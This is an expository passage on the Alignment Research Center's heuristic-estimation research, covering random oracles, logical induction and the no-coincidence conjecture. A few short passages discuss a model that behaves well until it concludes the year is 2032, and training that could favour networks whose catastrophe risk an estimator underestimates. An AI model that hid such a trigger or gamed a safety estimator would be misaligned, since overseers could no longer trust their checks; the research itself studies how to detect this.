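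The decomposition theorem can also miss rare events. Let g be 1 when a model causes a disaster and 0 otherwise, and suppose disasters happen on one input in a trillion. With ε = 0.01, the function h = 0 passes every test, so the method stops before its first step. Detecting the disasters would require an ε below 10⁻¹², which raises the limit on the number of steps to more than 10²⁴.

Pseudorandomness also doesn't give us a way to certify that a given circuit looks random. Goldreich and his co-authors could prove that their function looks random because they had built it from a generator for that purpose. SHA-256 has no secret key, so the definition doesn't apply to it, and cryptographers who treat it as random rely on an idealization called the random oracle model. AES, a widely used cipher, does have a key, but the evidence that it looks random is only that experts have tried for more than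 two decades to distinguish it from a random permutation and haven't found a practical method. Nobody has spent that long looking for dependence among the neurons of any particular network, and training isn't designed to make them look independent.

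## What does the random oracle model show about useful idealizations?

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns an input of almost any length into a short string. Cryptographers treat it as random, even though it has no secret key, because many practical schemes have no other proof of security. But they have stated their assumption exactly, which has let them find out where it fails.

### A random function that anyone can query

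Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, turned a common habit into an explicit method. Designers already expected a lot from hash functions. For example, they expected that nobody could find a short input for which MD5, a popular function with 128-bit outputs, gives more than 120 ones. No formal definition covered all these expectations, and Bellare and Rogaway weren't sure that anyone could find one. They suggested assuming that the function is completely random:

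1. Define the problem in a world with a random oracle, a function that gives every possible input an independent random output. Everyone, including an attacker, can ask for its value at any input.
2. Design an efficient scheme for that world.
3. Prove that the scheme is secure there.
4. Replace the oracle with a real hash function.

Digital signatures show how such a proof works. Let f be a function that rearranges the strings of some fixed length. Anyone can compute f, but only Alice can reverse it. If Alice signs a message m with f⁻¹(m), anyone can check the signature by applying f. But a forger can pick any string σ and compute f(σ). Then σ is a valid signature for the message f(σ), though that message is probably gibberish. Alice can prevent this by signing the message's hash, H(m), instead, so that the signature is f⁻¹(H(m)).

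If H is a random oracle, we can use any successful forger to reverse f at a point y of our choice:

1. Run the forger and answer its hash queries ourselves. For each new message, pick a random σ and give f(σ) as the hash. This looks random to the forger, and we already know that σ is the message's signature.
2. For one message, chosen at random, give y as the hash instead.
3. If the forger asks for Alice's signature on any of the other messages, supply the σ we picked.
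4. If the forger forges a signature on the message with hash y, that signature is f⁻¹(y).

A forger that makes q hash queries and succeeds with probability ε therefore lets us reverse f with probability about ε/q. This means nobody can forge signatures unless they can reverse f.

The proof works only because we can choose the hash values while the forger is running. The values of SHA-256 are already fixed, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged this and called the last step of their method "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience".

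The heuristic made schemes much more efficient. One earlier encryption scheme with a full proof evaluates f once for every bit of the message. If f's outputs have 2,048 bits, a 1,000-bit message becomes 2,048,000 bits long. Bellare and Rogaway's scheme evaluates f only once and turns the same message into 3,048 bits.

Bellare and Rogaway also warned that a real hash function might have structure that a random oracle lacks. MD5 processes its input in blocks, so someone who knows only the hash and length of a secret string can compute the hash of certain longer strings that begin with it. SHA-256, which came later, has the same weakness. They recommended modified functions, such as ones that output only part of the hash. They required the problem and the scheme to be "independent" of the hash function, but did not define the term.

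### All zeros from SHA-256

The earlier estimate of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, for the chance that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros relies on a similar idealization. But Christiano and colleagues start inside the circuit rather than assuming at the outset that SHA-256 is random. They presume that the inputs to each operation are independent, which makes nearly every intermediate value uniformly random, so each output bit is 1 half the time. They then presume that the output bits are independent of one another and that different inputs give independent outputs. On average, one input gives all zeros, with a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more.

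Nobody can check the answer for SHA-256 itself, but we can test the same reasoning on a smaller version. If we hash all 65,536 inputs of 16 bits and keep only the first 16 bits of each output, each possible result should appear with a probability of about 63%, so we should see about 41,427 different results, give or take 80. A count of 35,000 would show that the presumption fails, at least for short inputs.

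The 63% estimate is also hard to change by much. Checking one input and finding that it doesn't give all zeros lowers the estimate by about 0.37 × 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues say that changes of roughly this size are easy to find, but that an argument for a change of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. Lowering the estimate that much by checking inputs one at a time would take more than 2¹²⁹ checks.

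### A scheme that tests for a real hash function

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) proves that some signature schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. It proves the same for encryption, assuming that secure encryption schemes exist in the random oracle model. The proof relies on real hash functions having short descriptions. A program for SHA-256 takes up a few kilobytes, whereas a table of a random function with 256-bit inputs and outputs would need 256 × 2²⁵⁶ bits.

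In outline, the construction adds a harmful rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a computer program, with m itself as the input, and compares the output with the hash of m. If the two are equal, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise the signer signs m as usual.

With a random oracle, this rule is harmless. The hash of m is a random string unrelated to whatever program m contains, so it equals that program's output with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. An attacker who tries a billion messages has less than a 2⁻²²⁶ chance of getting the key.

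With SHA-256, the attacker sends a program for SHA-256 as the message m. Running the program on m gives m's SHA-256 hash, so the two strings are always equal and the signer reveals the key. The same attack works for any other hash function, because the attacker supplies the program. Choosing the function at random from a large family doesn't help either, since everyone who uses the scheme has to know which function was chosen.

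The signer needs a time limit, but some hash functions will take longer than any limit fixed in advance. Canetti and his co-authors solve this by having the attacker attach a short proof of what the program outputs, which the signer can check much faster than it can run the program.

They could add a similar rule to almost any cryptographic scheme. So a security proof in the random oracle model can't guarantee that a scheme has any secure implementation.

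### Why practitioners kept using it

No sensible designer would include a rule that reveals the secret key, and Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural". They did not claim that any scheme in the literature had this flaw. Practitioners could therefore accept the theorem and keep using the model.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi drew such different conclusions that they wrote them up separately. Canetti considered the model a bad abstraction. He pointed out that forging signatures in a scheme that uses SHA-256 would not necessarily give a way to reverse f, so the proof no longer ties the scheme's security to a well-studied problem. Goldreich thought the model might be useful as a sanity check, since a scheme that is insecure even with a random oracle should be thrown out. Halevi called the model a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards with proofs in the model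 to standards without them. He suspected that successful schemes share some feature that nobody had yet identified.

Koblitz and Menezes (2015) went further in defending the model. In *The random oracle model*, they argued there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness. They also gave examples of protocols whose designers had avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the original protocols did not have.

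Canetti is right about what a proof in the model establishes, but practical experience supported Halevi's view. Unlike the logicians who disagreed about George the chaplain, the three authors agreed on the theorem and disagreed only about what to do in practice.

A narrower goal is sometimes achievable. Kobbi Nissim showed that for certain relations between inputs and outputs, designers who know the relation and the input length in advance can build a family of functions for which nobody can find an input that has that relation to its output. Cryptographers have since used specially designed hash functions to replace the random oracle in some protocols, with proofs based on standard assumptions.

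### A standard protocol fails

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced one of the most common uses of random oracles in 1986. Suppose a company claims that a long computation gave a certain output, and a customer wants to check this without repeating it. In an interactive proof, the customer sends random challenges and the company answers them. If the claim is false, the company can pass only a few of the possible challenges, so it has almost no chance of fooling the customer unless it can predict which ones it will get.

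The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far. The company can then write the whole proof without the customer, and anyone can check it later. If the hash function is a random oracle, any change to the company's claim gives a new random challenge, so cheating remains impractical.

Researchers had already shown that the transformation can fail with real hash functions, but only for protocols they had designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that it also fails for a standard protocol that people use in practice. For every hash function, an attacker can construct a computation and an accepted proof of a false claim about the computation's output. The computation includes the hash function itself, so the attacker can anticipate the challenge and arrange for the false claim to pass. As in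 1998, the attack depends on fitting a description of the hash function into something the attacker chooses.

They also show that someone can rewrite any computation so that it gives the same result on every input but has an accepted proof of a false output of their choice. The proof's security therefore depends on how the computation is written as well as on what it computes.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier considers the attack theoretically exciting but "highly contrived", and doesn't expect it to break real systems. In *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Canetti says it might be time to revisit other results that cryptographers think they have proven.

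The 2025 attack uses an ordinary protocol but a contrived computation. That doesn't protect a system that accepts computations from strangers, since an attacker can submit a contrived one. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest allowing only computations too simple to include the hash function, but they don't know whether this is enough.

### Facts that refer to the function itself

Cryptographers could find these failures because they had exact definitions of both a random oracle and security. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of breaking it. Default logic was also exactly defined, which helped Hanks and McDermott find the shooting problem, but the logicians had no exact definition of a reasonable conclusion.

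The random oracle model applies to the whole function or not at all, whereas a heuristic estimator must calculate how much a particular flaw changes its estimate. Suppose someone proved that every output of SHA-256 has an even number of ones. Half of all 256-bit strings have an even number of ones, including the all-zeros string. Each input's chance of mapping to that string would double to 2⁻²⁵⁵, and the chance that at least one input maps to it would rise from 63% to 1 − 1/e², or about 86%. If the number of ones were always odd, the chance would fall to 0.

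An estimator that can revise its estimates also needs a rule for which facts to use. Christiano and colleagues explain why with a model that treats the primes as a random set, including each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. If we can pick any provable property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, we can reach any conclusion.

We can do the same with SHA-256, which has the property "this function is SHA-256, or it never outputs all zeros". A random function from 256 bits to 256 bits has a 37% chance of never outputting all zeros, but only one chance in 2^(256 × 2²⁵⁶) of being SHA-256. So nearly every function with the property never outputs all zeros, and if we condition on the property, the estimated probability that SHA-256 outputs all zeros for some input falls from 63% to almost 0. If we replace "never outputs" with "sometimes outputs", the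 estimate rises to almost 1.

This false argument refers to SHA-256 by name, much as the attacker in the 1998 scheme sends a program for the hash function. Bellare and Rogaway tried to exclude such cases by requiring schemes to be independent of the hash function, and Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to reject spurious arguments. Both exclusions are informal. People can easily see that the even number of ones is a good reason to change the estimate and that the "SHA-256 or never all zeros" property is not, but an estimator needs a formal rule to tell them apart.

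ARC's later conjecture avoids one version of this problem because it draws the context c at random, whereas an attacker chooses the message in the 1998 scheme. A random c is unlikely to contain a program designed to defeat the estimator. But ARC also hopes to train networks to lower an estimated probability of catastrophe. This training could favour weights whose risk is underestimated as well as weights that are actually safe, so the network would no longer be independent of the estimator. Preventing this depends on updating the explanation as the network trains, which ARC hopes to do but has not shown to be possible.

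## Does logical induction already provide the missing theory?

ARC's estimator needs a formal rule for revising estimates of fixed facts, such as whether SHA-256 ever outputs all zeros. Ordinary probability theory can't provide one. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then the claim that it is a 7 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so this claim must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who obeys these laws exactly can't be unsure of any provable fact, however long it would take to prove.

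Philosophers have discussed this problem since at least 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities of logical sentences to be coherent. Later researchers proposed ways to assign these probabilities, though one attractive proposal has no computable approximation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact criterion for reasoning well about such facts and an algorithm that meets it.

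### A market in mathematical statements

A hypothetical market sells shares in mathematical statements. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. The market posts new prices every day, while a slow process publishes more theorems over time. By day n, for example, the process might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

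A trader is a program that places an order each day to buy and sell shares at the posted prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. The order may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent with the theorems published by then. A trader exploits the market if, across all days, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

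Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a few dollars until the theorem is published, then gains 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ, and a share of φ costs 20 cents while a share of ψ costs 30. Ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, because at least one of φ and ψ is true.

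An older argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. By that standard, a bookmaker who knows one theorem that we don't can always beat us. Garrabrant and colleagues' weaker criterion requires protection only against unlimited losses to efficient traders.

### Prices that no trader can beat

"Logical Induction" proves that such a market exists by constructing one. Suppose first that there is one trader and one statement with price p, and that the trader buys T(p) shares, where a negative number means selling. A rule moves the price from p to p + T(p), except that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. Because T is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some price unchanged. At that price the trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it can't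 make a profit. For example, the price is 70 cents if T(p) = 0.7 − p, and $1 if the trader always buys one share.

The same argument works for many statements at once. A computer may not find the fixed point exactly, but it can find prices that limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gain never exceeds $1.

Without continuity, this would fail for a statement such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". A trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would always profit. A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither. In a logical inductor, the prices of such statements converge to 50 cents.

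There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the construction combines them into one:

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid order within its limit, it doesn't trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. Make a version of each trader for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, and shrink its trades whenever they could make it lose more than b in total.
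3. Multiply the trades of the k-th trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add up all the trades.
4. Each day, set prices that the combined trader can't beat.

All the versions together can lose at most $2, the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If one trader could gain without limit, its scaled-down gains would eventually outweigh these losses, and the combined trader would also gain without limit. But the combined trader never gains as much as $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

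### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues collected properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a theory and proved that ten of them follow from the criterion. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could profit from this forever.

For example, the price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and gain 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, which means they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1.

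The more useful theorems concern the prices of statements that nobody has proved yet. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Let statement n be that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Statement n is quick to write down, but checking it might take until long after day n. Still, the price of statement n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying shares at a discount and waiting for the program to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

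Many facts have no pattern that an efficient program can find. Let statement n be that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select a subset of these digits in which 7 appears more or less than a tenth of the time in the long run. Then the price of statement n on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Once the theorem-proving process reaches the digit, the price moves to 0 or $1. The assumption that no such method exists resembles pseudorandomness, but it needs no secret seed because it concerns long-run frequencies in one fixed sequence.

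Logical inductors are also calibrated. Of the statements priced near 80 cents, the fraction that are true approaches 80% if it converges. It may not converge if, for example, the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π decides whether each whole block is true or false. A price of 50 cents is right for each new block, but after a true block of a billion, at least 90% of all the statements so far are true.

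Logical inductors also provably have a property called self-trust. If we condition on a statement's future price being above 95 cents, the inductor's probability for the statement is at least about 95%. Today's price approaches today's expectation of any later price. This is a long-run version of iterated estimation, the property that ARC wanted for its estimators.

No computable method that is coherent in the limit can also make the probability of a general rule approach 1 as we check more of its cases, though we might want this property. A logical inductor therefore comes to assign a high probability to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to a million characters long, or any other length we can compute. But the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at all does not approach 1.

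### Right eventually

None of these theorems gives a day by which prices must be accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market still meets the criterion if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could set every price to 50 cents for the first billion days, and all the theorems would still hold. The criterion therefore doesn't limit how wrong a particular price can be on a given day.

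The construction in "Logical Induction" does limit a trader's profits, but only very loosely. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other versions lose at most $2, so the k-th trader with a budget of $1 can gain up to about 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. For the hundredth trader, that is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If this trader gains 10 cents each time the market repeats some mistake, the limit allows about 8 × 10³¹ repetitions.

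The algorithm is also extremely slow. To set each day's prices, it searches through possible lists of prices and tests each list against every way of making the traded statements true or false. For 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ ways. The algorithm also cannot focus on the statements that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that allowing only faster traders, such as those that run in time proportional to n², would make the algorithm faster, but it would miss more patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes it as a partial solution.

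A logical inductor can estimate numbers as well as probabilities. Suppose a network's average output is between 0 and 1, and the claims that it is above 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 have prices of $1, 90 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents. The estimate is the average of the four prices, 0.625, and more thresholds would make it finer. But for a single network we don't know how long to wait before trusting the estimate, whereas ARC's matching sampling principle specifies both the allowed error and the computing time.

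The lack of a deadline matters most for rare failures. One example is the model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. A trader that has analysed the model's weights could profit by betting on the change, but only once, and the criterion permits any finite profit. A market can therefore assign the failure almost zero probability until it happens and still be a logical inductor.

### Reading an argument or checking its record

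Christiano and colleagues have another objection that would apply even if the algorithm were fast. They want an estimator that revises its estimate when someone gives it the twin-prime argument. A logical inductor doesn't take arguments as input. It would come to rely on such arguments only after they had led to good predictions in other cases.

The earlier circuit, which outputs the AND of ten apparently unrelated bits, has a 1/1,024 probability of outputting 1 under the presumption of independence. Suppose that every day the market has to price the claim that a new circuit of this kind outputs 1. The price might start at 50 cents, but traders who presume independence would profit by selling at that price, and it would eventually fall to about a tenth of a cent. Now suppose someone proves that two of the bits in today's circuit are almost always equal. A heuristic estimator should roughly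 double its estimate as soon as it receives the proof, but the market price will double today only if traders who make this sort of correction have already earned enough to move it.

One might try to supply the heuristic argument as an extra axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a new statement produces another logical inductor, but this guarantee is also only for the long run. In their example, the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 is 12 cents and the price of ψ alone is 1 cent, because the market's prices don't yet reflect how "and" works for these statements. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ, so they cap the result at 100%. The important step in a heuristic argument is the decision to multiply two probabilities because nobody has pointed out a relation between them. That decision isn't an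 axiom, and the argument's proved steps are theorems that the market will eventually receive anyway.

Christiano and his co-authors think mathematicians are much like a logical inductor. Mathematicians have seen arguments from independence predict well, and they trust these arguments without a formal account of which ones are valid. A neural network trained to predict whether mathematical statements are true might also become a good heuristic estimator. Logical induction describes a way of learning such an estimator, but ARC wants to know what the network would have learned. If a good, efficient estimator exists, some trader on the list uses it, but the construction doesn't identify that trader.

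### Betting against an estimator

Even so, logical induction is good evidence that reasoning about computations can be both revisable and exactly defined. Default logic was also exactly defined, but Reiter had no comparable criterion that implied the conclusions he wanted. Christiano and colleagues concede that such theories may help clarify the standards for judging a heuristic estimator.

One such standard would be to treat an estimator's outputs as prices and ask whether an efficient trader could profit from them forever. The estimator that always returns the midpoint of the proven bounds fails this test. It prices the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 50 cents each, although exactly one of them equals 1. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $2, pay out $1, and repeat this with the next pair of bits. Cumulant propagation fails when it estimates a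 variance as −1.2, because a trader would be paid $1.20 to take something worth at least $0. Both failures can be shown without relying on intuitions about which arguments are reasonable.

However, the test would also reject estimators that ARC wants to allow. In the earlier example of a function that always outputs 1, a mechanistic estimator returns almost 0 until it finds a structural reason for the outputs. Given an endless supply of such functions, a trader could win every time by betting that the untested outputs are also 1. A logical inductor would learn from those losses, but a mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to generalise from them without a structural reason. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of weakness, since they don't require heuristic estimates to be calibrated.

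An estimator could also pass the test by learning from past results and ignoring every argument it receives. To adapt the criterion, ARC would probably have to admit only traders that profit by deduction, which would require a definition of "mechanistic" that ARC doesn't yet have.

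## Does settling for typical cases make the problem tractable?

A logical inductor's guarantees cover every efficient trader, but they don't limit how long the inductor may take to meet them. ARC sets a time limit but requires its estimators to be accurate only on average over many questions, so they may be badly wrong about a few.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every instance of a problem, including any an opponent designed to be hard, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution of instances. For circuits, the difference is very large.

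### Hard circuits and typical circuits

A circuit with 100 input bits could check a proposed school timetable and output 1 if the timetable breaks no rules. Some input makes the circuit output 1 exactly when a workable timetable exists. If we had a fast way to tell whether any given circuit ever outputs 1, we could also find a workable timetable. We would first test the whole circuit. If it can output 1, we would fix the first bit to 1 and test again, change the bit to 0 if the answer was no, and repeat this for each remaining bit. This would take at most 101 tests.

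The same trick would solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists therefore call the question NP-hard and expect that no fast method works for every circuit. Counting the inputs that give a 1 is #P-hard, and it is at least as difficult as deciding whether there are any, because the decision follows from the count.

These results concern worst-case circuits. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026), which studies another problem with random instances, notes that the classical theory of NP-hardness does not apply to average-case problems. Typical circuits can even be trivial, since some natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce ones that give the same output on every input, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. A single run of such a circuit gives its exact average output.

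NP-hardness also doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires no more accuracy than sampling already achieves on every circuit.

### What the principle averages over

The versions of the principle differ in what they average over.

| Version | Accurate on average over | Must work for every |
|---|---|---|
| Main | contexts | architecture, parameter setting and tolerance |
| Train and explain | contexts and training seeds | architecture, training algorithm and tolerance |
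| Random programs | programs | tolerance |

The last version comes from an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2025 post. It concerns a randomly chosen program, which the computer stops after a million steps, and the estimator receives no explanation of the program.

A limit on average error also limits the error on each program. Suppose all outputs are between 0 and 1, and one program is chosen with probability 2⁻²⁰. The variance of an output is at most 1/4, so the average squared error may be at most ε²/4, and the squared error on this program can be at most 2²⁰ times that. This limit is too loose to matter when the estimator has little time, but with time for 2.6 billion runs, the estimate must be within 0.01 of the truth. Given enough time, the estimator has to be accurate on every program, however intricate. The post calls this claim arguably bold and says that such an estimator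 would probably have to search systematically for structure.

The main version of the principle requires a suitable explanation π for every setting of the parameters, including one chosen by an opponent, rather than averaging over settings. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every input in every context. Sampling then makes no error, so the estimator must return exactly 1, which it may do only if π contains a reason why the output is always 1. The principle therefore depends on such a reason always existing.

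### A reason for every coincidence

Eric Neyman's post on the no-coincidence principle begins with mathematician Timothy Gowers's maxim that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason behind it. For example, suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. If the digits were random, the share would typically be within about 0.03 percentage points of 10%, so we would expect someone to find an explanation, if not a proof.

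Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 and 11 leave remainder 1. This imbalance continues in a certain sense among larger primes. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for it, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

Some surprising facts need no explanation. Hilton proposes judging a coincidence by how many bits it takes to state. There are about 1,000 statements of 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, around 10 should be true by luck.

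In 2023 ARC turned Gowers's maxim into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit rearranges the strings of a given length. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

To see how unlikely P is, suppose C rearranges the strings at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. If we treat these chances as independent, the probability that it never happens is

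(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, we would expect about a million such inputs, and the probability of finding none is about 10^(−455,000).

Some circuits do have property P, such as one that flips every bit, so that an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Neyman suggests generating random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 possible rearrangements of three-bit strings. For n = 20, specifying one such circuit takes about 230,000 bits, so the bit-flipping circuit comes up with a probability of at least about 10^(−70,000). This is vastly larger than 10^(−455,000), so luck is a very poor explanation when a circuit has property P.

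The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:

- For every circuit C with property P, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V doesn't accept with any π.

ARC tried simpler properties before P. The first was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1, but a verifier could check this well enough by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without reading π. Sampling doesn't help with P, because finding an input that violates it would typically take about 2ⁿ tries. ARC chose reversible circuits because random ones behave much more like random functions than ordinary random circuits do.

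### Why 99% and not all

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. For example, we can easily prove that a timetable exists by showing one, and NP = coNP would mean that there is also always a short proof when no timetable exists.

Any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three strings unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1, and in n ones if D(x) = 0. So the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post has "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip for "unsatisfiable".) A perfect verifier for P would give us short proofs that D never outputs 1 and so, if D checks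 timetables, that no valid timetable exists.

Comparing two circuits also remains hard in the worst case when the circuits are reversible. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that deciding whether two reversible circuits do the same thing is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary circuit never outputs 1.

Other mistakes are unavoidable because P can hold by luck. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Whether P holds then depends on only 2ⁿ cases, each of which violates P with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so P holds for about 37% of such circuits. V has to accept these, and nothing in their structure distinguishes them from the other 63%, so V will accept many of the others too.

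The exact figure of 99% may not matter much. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies that verifiers exist for every error rate above zero. But there are only finitely many circuits of each size, so a small enough rate allows no errors at all. Unless NP = coNP, the verifier must therefore become much slower as the rate shrinks.

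There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that when small reversible circuits in experiments had property P, the reason was obvious from looking at the circuit. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's agenda, but adds that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while.

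### Random neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that very wide networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU averages 1/√(2π), so it meets them only if we subtract that constant.

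The reason is what happens to correlations from one layer to the next. Suppose we give a network two inputs and a neuron's values on them have correlation k. If we write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the correlation in the next layer is

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + ⋯) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + ⋯).

The coefficient a₀ is the function's average. If it isn't zero, even uncorrelated values become correlated in the next layer. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and approaches 1 in deep networks. With the shifted ReLU, the same correlation falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and approaches 0.

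Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. As printed, the property is that no input made of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. About 37% of random networks have this property if the outputs behave independently, because there are 2ⁿ such inputs and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of doing so. A verifier that accepts all of these networks can't reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the outputs would fix this, since we would then expect 2^(n/2) violations instead of one.

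A harder problem is that the outputs are less independent than those of reversible circuits. The dependence shrinks only polynomially as the network grows, and Dunbar and Aaronson think making it exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. Their analysis also uses an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

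### A critic who partly changed his mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, left unconvinced by the idea of heuristic arguments. He thought ARC was trying to merge two unrelated things, logic and statistics. Simple statistical models often work well in number theory, but also in many other fields, and he saw no sign of a general theory behind their success.

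The no-coincidence principle and a conversation with Scott Aaronson changed Vaintrob's mind. To find every reason why a circuit might behave surprisingly, we need both mathematical and statistical reasoning. One circuit might always output 0 because it searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and there isn't one, which is a mathematical reason. In another circuit, an output bit might depend on only three input bits. If we treat that part of the circuit as random, the bit is 0 for all eight input combinations with probability 1/256, which is a statistical reason. Vaintrob now considers finding a language that covers both kinds of reasoning to be a real research problem.

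He still has two doubts. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, so there may be reasons we can never find. Cryptography can also hide a reason from anyone who doesn't have a secret key. He thinks these problems almost certainly rule out any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle, and he would prefer ARC to study particular systems instead of universal questions.

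ARC's conjecture avoids part of both problems. V can accept an unproved claim, such as the Riemann hypothesis, as long as this doesn't make it accept too many random circuits. π only has to exist, so it can contain the secret key. The cryptographic doubt applies much more strongly to the train-and-explain version, where an algorithm has to find π.

### Trained networks are not typical

The conjecture requires V to accept every circuit with property P, however unusual, but only requires it to reject most random circuits. Among a million random circuits with n = 20, probably none has property P, but V may accept up to about 10,000 of them. So a random circuit that V accepts almost certainly lacks P, and acceptance shows only that the circuit is unusual.

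A trained network is always unusual by this standard, because training finds weights that would almost never come up at random. Every trained network could therefore be among the 1% where V is allowed to be wrong. Even if the conjecture is true, V could accept false explanations for every network that anyone trains.

Refuting the conjecture wouldn't settle whether neural networks can be explained either. A single contrived family of circuits with no short explanations would refute it, and training might never produce anything similar. Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is false, we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models, but that would follow more easily if such circuits were common. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and lead it to change direction.

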